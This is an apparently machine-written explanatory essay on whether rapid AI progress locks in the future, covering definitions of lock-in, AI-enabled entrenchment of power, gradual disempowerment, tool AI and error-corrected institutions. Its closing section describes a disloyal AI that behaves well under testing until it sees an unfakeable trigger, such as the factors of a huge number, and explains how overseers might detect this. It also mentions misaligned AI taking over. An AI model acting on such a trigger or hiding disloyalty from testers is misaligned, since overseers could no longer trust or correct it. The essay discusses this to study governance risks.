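# Whether fast AI development locks in the future without anyone deciding to

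## What lock-in is, and how it can happen without a decision

In the study of humanity's long-term future, lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. The feature might be who governs and by what values, or whether humans survive. Writers on artificial intelligence worry about lock-in because AI may give a government or a company ways of keeping power that no earlier ruler had. Some hope that humanity can develop AI fast and leave the permanent choices for later. Others doubt this is possible, because ordinary use of AI might settle those choices first.

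### The cost of delay and the cost of a mistake

The hope starts from a trade-off that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, then 10^23 people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. Counting simulated minds as well as biological ones raises the loss to about 10^29 lives per second. For anyone who adds up welfare across people and does not discount the future, this looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible.

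Bostrom, however, argued that cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a settled universe produced value at an even rate for one billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose one percent of the total. A one-point rise in the chance of losing everything carries the same expected loss. The philosopher Toby Ord came to a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). Galaxies recede beyond humanity's reach every year, but the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion, so losing one percent would take about fifty million years.

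The risk in this comparison is existential risk, which Bostrom defined as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers cases where civilisation survives but can never achieve most of what it could have.

The conclusion depends on the ethics. People who care mainly about those now alive have a stronger reason to hurry, because some of those people will die during any delay. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that people with this view would have to balance deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe. A working paper by Bostrom (2026), with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", considers the question from their point of view.

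William MacAskill and Guive Assadi raised a different objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. They imagine that engineered pathogens create a 1% chance of human extinction this century, and that a strong world government would remove this risk but permanently impose a degree of authoritarian control that makes the future 5% less valuable. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, compared with 95% with it, so someone who looked only at existential risk would choose the government, the worse option. A permanent change well short of catastrophe can therefore matter more than a small chance of extinction, which is why MacAskill and Assadi want people to look for ways to postpone irreversible decisions or make them better.

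If delaying AI does little harm on a cosmic scale but hurts people alive today, and permanent mistakes hurt everyone, then an attractive plan is to develop AI quickly, use it to cure diseases and create wealth, and put off irreversible commitments until people have had time to think. "Separation" here refers to this plan. Its appeal is option value, the extra value of a choice that keeps later choices open while people learn more.

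MacAskill and Ord have both promoted a version of the waiting period called "the long reflection", a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a flourishing society would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill widened the idea to any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. His provisional list of what such a state might need includes material abundance, technological capability, and keeping a wide variety of futures possible. He asks whether society should speed AI up or slow it down to get there, but does not settle the question. For society to have both the capability and the open futures, people must be able to acquire the first without losing the second on the way.

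### Three accounts of lock-in

The term "lock-in" has an older use in the history of technology, alongside "path dependence", which means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) illustrates both with Britain's railways, whose companies fought a "gauge war" over the width of the track until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. The paper uses "path dependence" for the way history channels a technology along one course, and "lock-in" for the way an established choice becomes hard to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as the stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice effectively rules out the alternatives. A country could still relay its railways if it were willing to pay, but writers on the long-term future mean something that lasts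 far longer, and they disagree about how to define it.

In Ord's account, which is the closest to everyday speech, a civilisation undergoes lock-in when key aspects of its future become "almost impossible to change". Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia it never escapes.

The word "impossible" in Ord's wording is ambiguous, as a thought experiment of MacAskill's shows. Suppose that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to train an AI that closely imitated his personality, and had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Any majority of the copies could call a free election and nobody would stop them, but they never would, because they all share Stalin's personality. Change is easy for the rulers and almost impossible for everybody else, so whether this society counts as locked in under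 Ord's wording depends on whose abilities count.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman rejected Ord's definition for this reason in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They add that the problem gets worse with artificial minds, since it is unclear whether an AI built to dislike a reform has the option of carrying it out. Their own definition, which uses probabilities, says that a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards.

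Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use these probabilities to mean the forecasts of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. This observer treats as random only what is effectively unpredictable, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. The observer would give almost no chance to an election under the copies of Stalin, at least if no outside power intervened, so that regime counts as lock-in on this account regardless of what the copies are free to do.

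The same authors single out value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. They also count cases that are not permanent but last millions of years and greatly affect how good the future is. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess from a thoughtful one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

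MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defined value lock-in as an event that makes a single value system, or a set of them, persist for an extremely long time. By Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill had come to regard "lock-in" as an awkward term, partly because the range of possible futures can narrow even while conditions keep changing. A society stuck permanently in a cycle of boom and bust would be one example. Another would be the United States or China becoming the world's dominant power after someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. The winner's form of government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect how well the distant future goes.

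MacAskill prefers the concept of persistent path dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the future. If the world settled permanently on one flag design, that might meet the first two conditions but would not meet the third.

MacAskill calls the 2023 definition the best available. He says that under it, lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no clear threshold, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". These two accounts therefore differ mostly in vocabulary. The disagreement with Ord is more substantive. Defining lock-in by what people are able to change directs attention to physical barriers and weapons, while defining it by what is likely to change also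 covers habits, incentives and the preferences of those in charge. The second definition also doesn't mention intention, so it allows for lock-in that nobody chose.

### Explicit and de facto lock-in

A binding constitution is the standard case of explicit lock-in. MacAskill describes how it might work once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A dominant actor, meaning a state, company or coalition that no other can overcome, writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The dominant actor then gives the AGI authority over the police and the army, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is disputed. Copies of the AGI in several places guard against accidents, and someone periodically reloads the original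 version to check that its successors have not drifted from the text. The founders would have chosen this arrangement deliberately, though whether it could last is a separate technical question.

The same tools would also work for narrower promises. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country could use advanced AI to commit itself irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if doing so would hurt the country itself.

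De facto lock-in happens when groups use their capabilities and compete, without anyone explicitly deciding to make anything permanent. MacAskill's example is the settlement of space. Suppose that defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, however far technology advances, and that whoever reaches a star first may keep it. The groups that are strongest when settlement begins will take most of the stars, and nobody will be able to take them back. Owners may trade or give away some systems later, but the final distribution will still depend heavily on the first one, even though each group only wanted territory and didn't set out to fix ownership permanently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a related case, in which independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, making it permanently infeasible for humanity to coordinate as a whole.

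Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the world's values could also stabilise by default, without anyone deciding that they should, if four conditions hold. They consider this combination "not very unlikely". First, no major technologies are left to invent, so new ones no longer disrupt society. Second, people no longer die of old age, so new generations do not replace them. Third, anyone can cheaply and reliably align an AGI with any goal, which means making it pursue that goal. Fourth, AI systems gain money and power equally well whatever their ultimate goals, so no set of values has an advantage.

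In a 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that the term "value lock-in" covers two very different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, many parties compete in a stable environment until the fittest values become the most common. Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to bring about the takeover. Firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change, and software decays even though it doesn't die.

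Hanson's distinction is sound, and it reveals a disagreement about how lock-in would happen without a decision. Competition keeps selecting among values if some of them help their holders win. That selection stops if AI systems serve every value equally well, as in the fourth condition above, and the values people happened to hold at the time remain. Long competition might also produce the same outcome from any starting point. The outcome would then never have been uncertain, so by the 2023 definition no lock-in event would have taken place.

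Lock-in can also be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to secure some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold later. An attractive design would resist all change except a few kinds that people endorse, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. People may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox".

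Hanson thinks this remedy could itself cause lock-in. A body strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to hold the world in a long reflection, would also be well placed to freeze values, and Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a body than under open competition. Separation has the same problem, because somebody has to enforce the waiting period.

### Rapid capability gain

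Rapid capability gain is growth in what AI can do that is fast compared with the time institutions need to respond. A pace that a software company can absorb may be far too quick for a legislature or a treaty conference. The reason for expecting the pace to rise dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

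Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides this process into three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that go into the next AI. The main delay is the training of a new leading model, which took about three months when the essay appeared.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better computer chips. Factories then have to adopt the designs and print a stock of chips, which takes many months.
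- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and run them. A new factory takes years.

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in that order. A loop speeds up over time only if doubling the effort more than doubles the output; otherwise progress jumps when AI takes over the work and may then slow down again. For software, the essay cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes values below the threshold of 1. Forethought puts the chance that the loop accelerates by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are all rough and set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

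The loops differ more in how suddenly they would act than in how capable they could eventually make AI. Even if software alone can't sustain acceleration, the slower loops could still make AI very capable in time. If star systems are easy to defend, the first division of them will last whether the technology to reach them takes five years to arrive or two hundred. But the longer period would give people more time to agree on a rule for dividing them before the first ships leave.

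## The argument that speed and irreversibility come together

The case against separation is that the benefits of AI come from the same abilities that make permanent control possible, and that people would start using those abilities before they had agreed on any limits. No single author has set out the whole argument. The version here is a reconstruction from several authors, some of whom accept only part of it:

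1. The abilities that yield the benefits of advanced AI also let whoever holds them enforce rules, stay in power and fix values.
2. When these abilities arrive quickly, governments and companies have reasons to use them before anyone has made rules for their use.
3. Measures that people adopt temporarily tend to last.

If all three premises are true, fast development removes options without anyone deciding to remove them.

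MacAskill comes closest to stating the whole argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He argues that an intelligence explosion could quickly bring dangerous weapons and persuasive new ideologies, so people in power would want to secure their position for at least a while, and would then find reasons to keep doing so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supply part of the second premise in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They mostly argue that very stable institutions are feasible, and discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to build them.

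### What each ability permits

"AI" covers several abilities, and the link between benefit and danger is closer for some than for others.

Much of the expected wealth would come from automated labour. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks such AI could greatly advance biology, neuroscience and economic development, but finds it deeply unclear whether society is mature enough to wield that much power.

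A ruler today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that some governments have fallen because their own security forces launched a coup, or could have stopped one and did not. A ruler whose army and civil service consist of obedient AI systems no longer faces that danger.

A law could keep AI out of the army and the police while allowing it in laboratories and factories. Soldiers could still refuse orders, but workers would lose the influence that comes from employers needing their labour and governments needing their taxes. A limit on how far automation goes within each job might preserve some of that influence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines take over too much,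 even though productivity keeps rising. A society that stopped before the collapse would have to give up the later productivity growth.

MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage almost any environmental risk, including disease, floods and droughts. Forecasting from large-scale data would also help leaders avoid the mistakes that led earlier leaders to lose power, and records about individuals would help them find opponents. Rules about which data an agency may collect can separate some of these uses, since forecasting a flood does not require a list of who attended a protest. These uses are harder to separate when the benefit is protection from other people, because an agency that wants to catch someone building a biological weapon at home has to monitor homes.

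Someone also has to check that such rules are followed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found that centralised systems under executive control often escape formal oversight, especially in security and military institutions. A limit on surveillance would matter most in these institutions.

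Reliable obedience is close to what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, and most other benefits of AI depend on it, because nobody can safely delegate work to an AI that ignores instructions. MacAskill also mentions a larger benefit, which is that two countries could agree that all their military and police AI will uphold a treaty between them, check each other's systems, and so avoid the losses of war. But AI soldiers that reliably follow orders will also never mutiny.

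People could fix values in the same way without meaning to. MacAskill expects most of the beings humanity creates to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. If moral progress depends on new generations forming their own views, designers who build today's morality into every new mind could end that progress, even without a dictator.

One possible limit is for governments to require AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, proposed this in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), along with required internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train a model to do something else. Cotra adds that a third party would have to verify compliance. The rule would protect people as long as the law itself restrains those in power. A ruler who controlled the legislature could still make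 the models obey by changing the law.

Leaving AI unreliable would not keep options open either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI will likely rule the world.

Persuasion is harder to regulate by purpose, because a tutor and a propagandist use much the same skill. AI that explains things well could improve education and help people give up harmful habits. Governments and companies could use the same skill to shape what each person thinks of them. Aguirre expects firms to produce content tailored to each person's weaknesses, and suggests laws against AI that impersonates people, stronger privacy rights, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. These rules would still allow honest explanation. But Aguirre admits that society's failure to control similar practices on social media "does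 not bode well".

Life extension is the easiest ability to separate from its political dangers. If AI-driven medicine stopped ageing, almost everyone would benefit, but rulers would no longer die of old age and make way for others. It is uncertain how much this matters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. This is presumably because most dictators lose power for some other reason before old age would kill them.

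A country could offer the treatment to everybody and still limit how long anyone may hold office. But term limits would not substitute for the gradual change in a society's values that comes as one generation replaces another. They would also face more determined opposition, because a leader who expects to live for centuries has more to gain from keeping power.

The first premise is therefore right about what these abilities permit, but it doesn't show that people must accept the dangerous use along with the beneficial one. Some limit on each ability would keep at least part of the benefit. But these limits are all rules, and legislators need time to write them and find someone able to enforce them.

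### Three pressures to act before there are rules

The second premise can hold even if leaders only want to stay safe and nobody plans to seize power. AI could do intellectual work much faster than people, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this would speed up both technological progress and the social processes that lead to wars and shifts of power. If these events became proportionally more frequent, people would live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Leaders who wanted to keep their positions and avoid violent conflict, even just for their natural lifetimes, might have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be.

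In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if AI never improves itself and developers stop adding computing power. At that pace, a leader with twenty years left to live would see two centuries' worth of such progress.

Political turmoil may not keep up with technology, since voters, strikers and rebels still decide at human speed. But leaders can act on the fear of turmoil alone, and some of what they do may be sensible. MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance could help those in power reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as an attack with widely available biological weapons, while also securing their own position. A leader could introduce surveillance to prevent a catastrophe and become more secure in power as a result.

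Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that much of the expense of stability comes at the start, so once society has paid it, making the arrangement last many times longer might be cheap. They concede that other costs could rise instead. The early investments might include central enforcement of international agreements, or a reorganisation of government so that officials can continuously vet essential AI systems.

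The need for protection creates a different pressure. Cotra compares it to police who need cars because criminals have cars. AI systems can already find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, so developers have to rely on AI to find and repair them in time. Cotra expects this pattern to spread. Auditors may need AI to catch AI-assisted fraud, the public may need it to filter out propaganda, and the police may need AI surveillance and drones to stop murders by intelligent drones. Eventually every country's armed forces would depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI-equipped forces.

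Each of these decisions is reasonable for whoever makes it, but together they could give enormous power to whoever supplies the best AI. According to Cotra, the leading companies have been within a few months of each other in recent years. If AI speeds up AI research, the same gap in months becomes a much larger gap in ability. Suppose a company is three months ahead and research speeds up twelvefold. By the time its rivals reach its current level, it will have made three years' worth of progress at the old pace. Ordinary institutions and all rival AI systems might then be unable to defend against that company's AI, and governments would have to rely on the company for protection from its own AI.

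Cotra acknowledges that her scenario depends heavily on how fast progress becomes. It also assumes that governments let the company keep control. A commenter on the essay thought partial or full nationalisation was more likely, which would give the same power to the executive branch.

Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but this is difficult to arrange, and a closer race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe. Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally. Customers would then have the same AI as the company but would still depend on the company to supply it.

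*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how competition could also deprive people of influence, even if no leader wants more power and no company pulls ahead. In this scenario, businesses replace workers and managers with AI because it does the job better or more cheaply, and those that hold back fall behind their competitors. AI systems produce more and more of the culture people consume. Governments come to draw their revenue from AI rather than from their citizens' labour, so they have less incentive to give citizens a say. As people matter less to the economy, they also find it harder to demand laws that protect their role, especially if AI-produced culture makes it difficult for them to organise.

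Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of influence to be global and permanent, and think it could lead to human extinction. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that accounts like this leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes people weaker and weaker, but do not consider feedback in the other direction, such as protest that leads to regulation. They portray the public as largely passive and assume that AI-equipped security forces would suppress any revolution.

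Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI during its strike. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, and Jedlička thinks they may be better able to organise than earlier workers.

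Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of social security and workers' rights, which could soften the effects of job losses. The Chinese Communist Party could use its control of the economy to slow the spread of AI, while the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. People might also react before AI becomes powerful enough to displace them. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden social change that happens because people expect a technological breakthrough and that may redirect or prevent it.

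Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Jedlička also accepts that governments that suppress an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, or even settle a society's path permanently, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt interrupted them.

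The critique is a convincing case against a smooth, uniform loss of human influence across the world, but a weaker case that people would regain that influence. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so workers have to win lasting protections before AI can replace them. Differences between countries help only if the countries that keep people in charge can compete economically and militarily with those that don't. If they can't, that competition may undo what people have won by resisting at home.

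### Why temporary measures last

Emergency powers are a familiar example of temporary measures that outlast their purpose. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) notes that states have historically expanded their authority during pandemics, security threats and economic shocks through measures that bypass normal democratic checks. Its proposed safeguards include sunset clauses, which automatically shut down an emergency AI system after a set time, and independent boards that can revoke permission earlier.

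MacAskill argues that even well-meaning leaders might resist such safeguards, because power helps people protect whatever they value and others are always competing for it. A democratic government might think it reckless to leave open the possibility that fascists take over later, and a fascist government would feel the same way about democrats. Both would want to extend their control, and each extension would give them more time to prepare the next.

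A motive to stay does not guarantee success. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Voters can remove a government and courts can strike down its orders, so the third premise needs an explanation of why they would stop doing so.

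*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which governments facing repeated crises take money and experts away from long-term prevention. Analysts leave because urgent work keeps interrupting what they were hired to do, and officials rely more on AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. After enough rounds of this, elections and budgets continue, but the institutions no longer have the expertise to challenge what the AI recommends. Sania and colleagues found that when several organisations run a system together, responsibility becomes so spread out that it is hard to hold anyone to account.

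Both explanations are plausible, and governments could address the problems they describe, for example by protecting the budget for prevention or naming one responsible official. They support the idea that temporary measures tend to last, but they do not show that a firm expiry date would fail.

### How strong a conclusion follows

People who say that fast AI development is incompatible with keeping options open may mean that, even in principle, no limit could separate the benefits from the dangers. The examples of life extension with term limits and flood forecasting without personal records refute that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also caution that, even where lasting institutions are feasible, almost nobody may want to build one that its founders could not later change.

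A weaker claim, which is harder to dismiss, is that speed and irreversibility can be separated in principle but not in practice when AI develops very fast, because institutions could never agree on the limits and enforce them in time. The three pressures would act at once, and a single country or company that went ahead might force the others to follow. But governments can pass some laws before the technology arrives, and AI might help them draft and enforce rules faster. The claim holds only if such preparation nearly always fails, and none of these authors has shown that it does.

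The weakest claim is that separation is less likely to succeed at high speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a legislature needs four years to put a rule into effect, and that each year there is a 10% chance that someone uses a new ability to entrench their power. The chance that this happens before the rule takes effect is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If faster progress raises the yearly chance to 30%, the total rises to 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. If the legislature can then cut its delay to one year, the total falls to 30%.

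In this example, the speed of AI development matters only relative to the speed of institutions, so a government could reduce the danger either by slowing AI down or by getting its rules ready sooner. The calculation also leaves out whether anyone can reverse the entrenchment afterwards. The three premises support this version well, and it is close to what MacAskill believes. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that events within our lifetimes will have persistent effects, and he expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

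### Speed or level of capability

The speed of AI progress is easy to confuse with the level of capability it reaches, because faster progress reaches high levels sooner. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lasting institutions are feasible, and their argument depends only on how capable AI is. They assume AI of roughly human ability, however long it took to develop, and say that superintelligence doesn't seem important to it.

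Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't depend on speed either, since businesses would replace people with cheaper AI even if it improved slowly. Sahoo's simulation of government after AGI also describes a process that takes decades. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without safeguards. Procedures for contesting AI decisions and guaranteed attention to high-impact problems delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures follow from the assumptions of a model of an imagined society, so they are better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

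Sahoo does recommend slowness, but in decision-making. He wants people to deliberate over high-impact decisions themselves, even where AI would be quicker, so that they keep the ability to govern. A society could in theory do this without slowing its AI laboratories, although competition with less patient societies would make that difficult.

Cotra's scenario involves both how fast AI improves and how capable it becomes. Police and armies come to depend on AI because of what other people's AI can do, and that would happen at any pace. A single company becomes unbeatable only if progress is so fast that a lead of a few months turns into a large gap. Slower development would therefore do more to prevent a monopoly than the dependence on AI.

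Slower progress doesn't always make resistance easier, either. Jedlička discusses a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up gradually until society collapses. A sudden breakthrough might alarm people into acting, whereas slow change gives them more time to act but less reason to. Speed is therefore not the only source of danger, contrary to the argument. It matters most where people are trying to make rules or where rivals are trying to keep up, and much less where everyone is content to let AI take over.

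### Tools without general autonomous systems

Aguirre responds to the argument by proposing limits on the kind of AI people build. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in a single system. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, is highly capable but narrow, while a small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. Systems that combine two of the three would be more useful but riskier, and would need careful management.

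Aguirre claims that such tools could give people almost everything they want from AI. Some of the most capable systems are narrow and need comparatively little computing power. AlphaFold, a scientific system from the AI company DeepMind, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as the language model GPT-4. Aguirre would give biologists and doctors tools like this instead of replacing them with AI. To stop developers from going further, governments would initially cap the computation behind any model at 10^27 elementary operations and its running speed at 10^20 operations per second. They could enforce the caps through the few companies that make specialised chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm.

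Aguirre acknowledges that the plan would delay cures for disease and a remedy for ageing. Aguirre thinks the delay is worth it, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of AGI if people later found a safe way to build it, while a disaster could not be undone. The same reasoning makes separation attractive, but Aguirre would postpone the most powerful systems as well as the political commitments. As with any delay, people who are already old or ill have more reason to object.

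Tool AI would most reduce the dangers of automated labour and reliable obedience, because a ruler could not hand the army and the civil service to AI systems that need human direction. It would reduce the dangers of data analysis and persuasion much less, since narrow tools can already be good at both. Aguirre accepts that personalised manipulation would remain a serious threat, that many people would probably still lose their jobs, and that companies or governments could still use AI to concentrate power.

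The boundary would also be hard to maintain. Pushing any one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others, and Aguirre suspects it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. The caps would become harder to maintain as chips got cheaper, and less useful as algorithms improved. In March 2025, Aguirre judged that tools were probably manageable if they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of that time, but AI has since moved well past that level.

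Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausible that AI well below human ability in some areas, or even the right combination of technologies other than AI, could make an institution extremely stable. If they are right, a ruler might be able to entrench a regime with tools that Aguirre's limits would permit.

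## Could AI make an institution last indefinitely?

The most detailed case that AI could make power permanent is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They claim that once AGI exists, people could build an institution that pursues almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goal might be to keep civilisation democratic, ban certain weapons, maintain reverence for a religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

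The claim is that such an institution is feasible under certain conditions. Its builders must want stability enough to devote resources to it, and they may need time after AGI arrives to develop systems with the right stabilising features. Most of the world's economic and military powers must also agree to set the institution up and let it defend itself. Even under those conditions, the institution could still fail because its goal became corrupted or unclear, its staff stopped pursuing that goal, or a disaster or an enemy destroyed the institution.

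### Storing values in minds

Writing preserves only part of what a person thinks. People can read the Bible today, but they cannot ask its authors about gene editing. Laws and constitutions have the same weakness, since their authors never considered most of the cases later generations have to decide.

A stored mind could answer new questions. One way to store a mind is whole-brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this could plausibly follow soon after AGI. Without emulation, the founders could discuss at length with an AGI how their goal applies to unusual cases. They could also leave the AGI a large amount of data about themselves, which it could use to predict what they would have thought. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the United States Constitution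 means.

### Protecting the copies

A digital mind is a long string of bits, and hardware occasionally corrupts a bit. Suppose that each copy of a bit is wrong with probability 0.01. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and the probability is about 0.00001. Each extra pair of copies makes errors roughly thirty times rarer, so reliability grows much faster than the storage required.

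Error correction can preserve digital information over very long periods. Suppose that a mind takes up 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes, that each copy of each bit has an independent 1% chance of failing each year, and that a machine compares the copies once a year and repairs any that disagree with the majority. With 37 copies, the chance of losing even one bit in a billion years is about 0.015%. Better error-correcting codes need much less storage. Under certain assumptions, the noisy-channel theorem from information theory implies that long messages can be stored with an arbitrarily small chance of error using a fixed multiple of the original storage.

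Errors can also build up while a computer runs the mind. To prevent this, several machines can carry out each part of a calculation and pass on the most common result. A calculation of w steps then takes a number of steps proportional to w log w, which is manageable even when w is huge.

These methods require data made of discrete symbols, which almost all AI systems already use. They also assume that errors are independent, so that one copy failing doesn't make another more likely to fail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this assumption reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting a computer and damaging every bit at once. If a tenth of the errors in the example came from events that corrupted every copy, the majority would be wrong at least 0.1% of the time, no matter how many copies there were.

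To guard against physical accidents, operators can keep copies in many parts of the world and replace any they lose. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

### Keeping AI systems loyal while they learn

An AI's values could drift even if its data were stored perfectly, because minds can change through learning as well as through damage. Error correction ensures that an AI's program runs as written, but the AI may still reach new conclusions about what matters. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, it could learn without altering them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's values might be too. Goals also depend on concepts, which can shift. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting persons might revise its idea of what a person is.

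Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would give the most authority to the minds that have changed least. The operators keep an unaltered copy of the original judge. For a difficult case, they start a fresh copy and tell it only what it needs to know. Their summary of the facts could influence the verdict, so they start several copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. If the verdict depends on the order, the operators know that something irrelevant has affected it.

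Resetting works less well for jobs that take long experience. An AI engineer may need months on a problem, and a reset would erase what it had learned. Other copies that have spent less time on the problem would supervise it and approve each new design. If a supervisor heard an accurate summary of what the engineer now wanted and was confident that this broke a rule the supervisor never wanted broken, that would be a sign that the engineer's goals had drifted. Supervisors could check that the engineer knew roughly what the central judge would decide and intended to follow that decision, so they would not all need to understand the institution's goal perfectly.

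The operators would also keep retesting their systems. They could put a copy of an AI through thousands of simulated crises, including some in which it could betray them. A disloyal AI might still behave well until it saw a signal that testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The testers would therefore also need to read the AI's internal computations, or supervise it whenever something unprecedented happened. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to sacrifice a lot for transparency could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this purpose.

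They propose majority voting to counter any random drift that remains. Many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds would judge the same question independently, and the institution would follow the majority.

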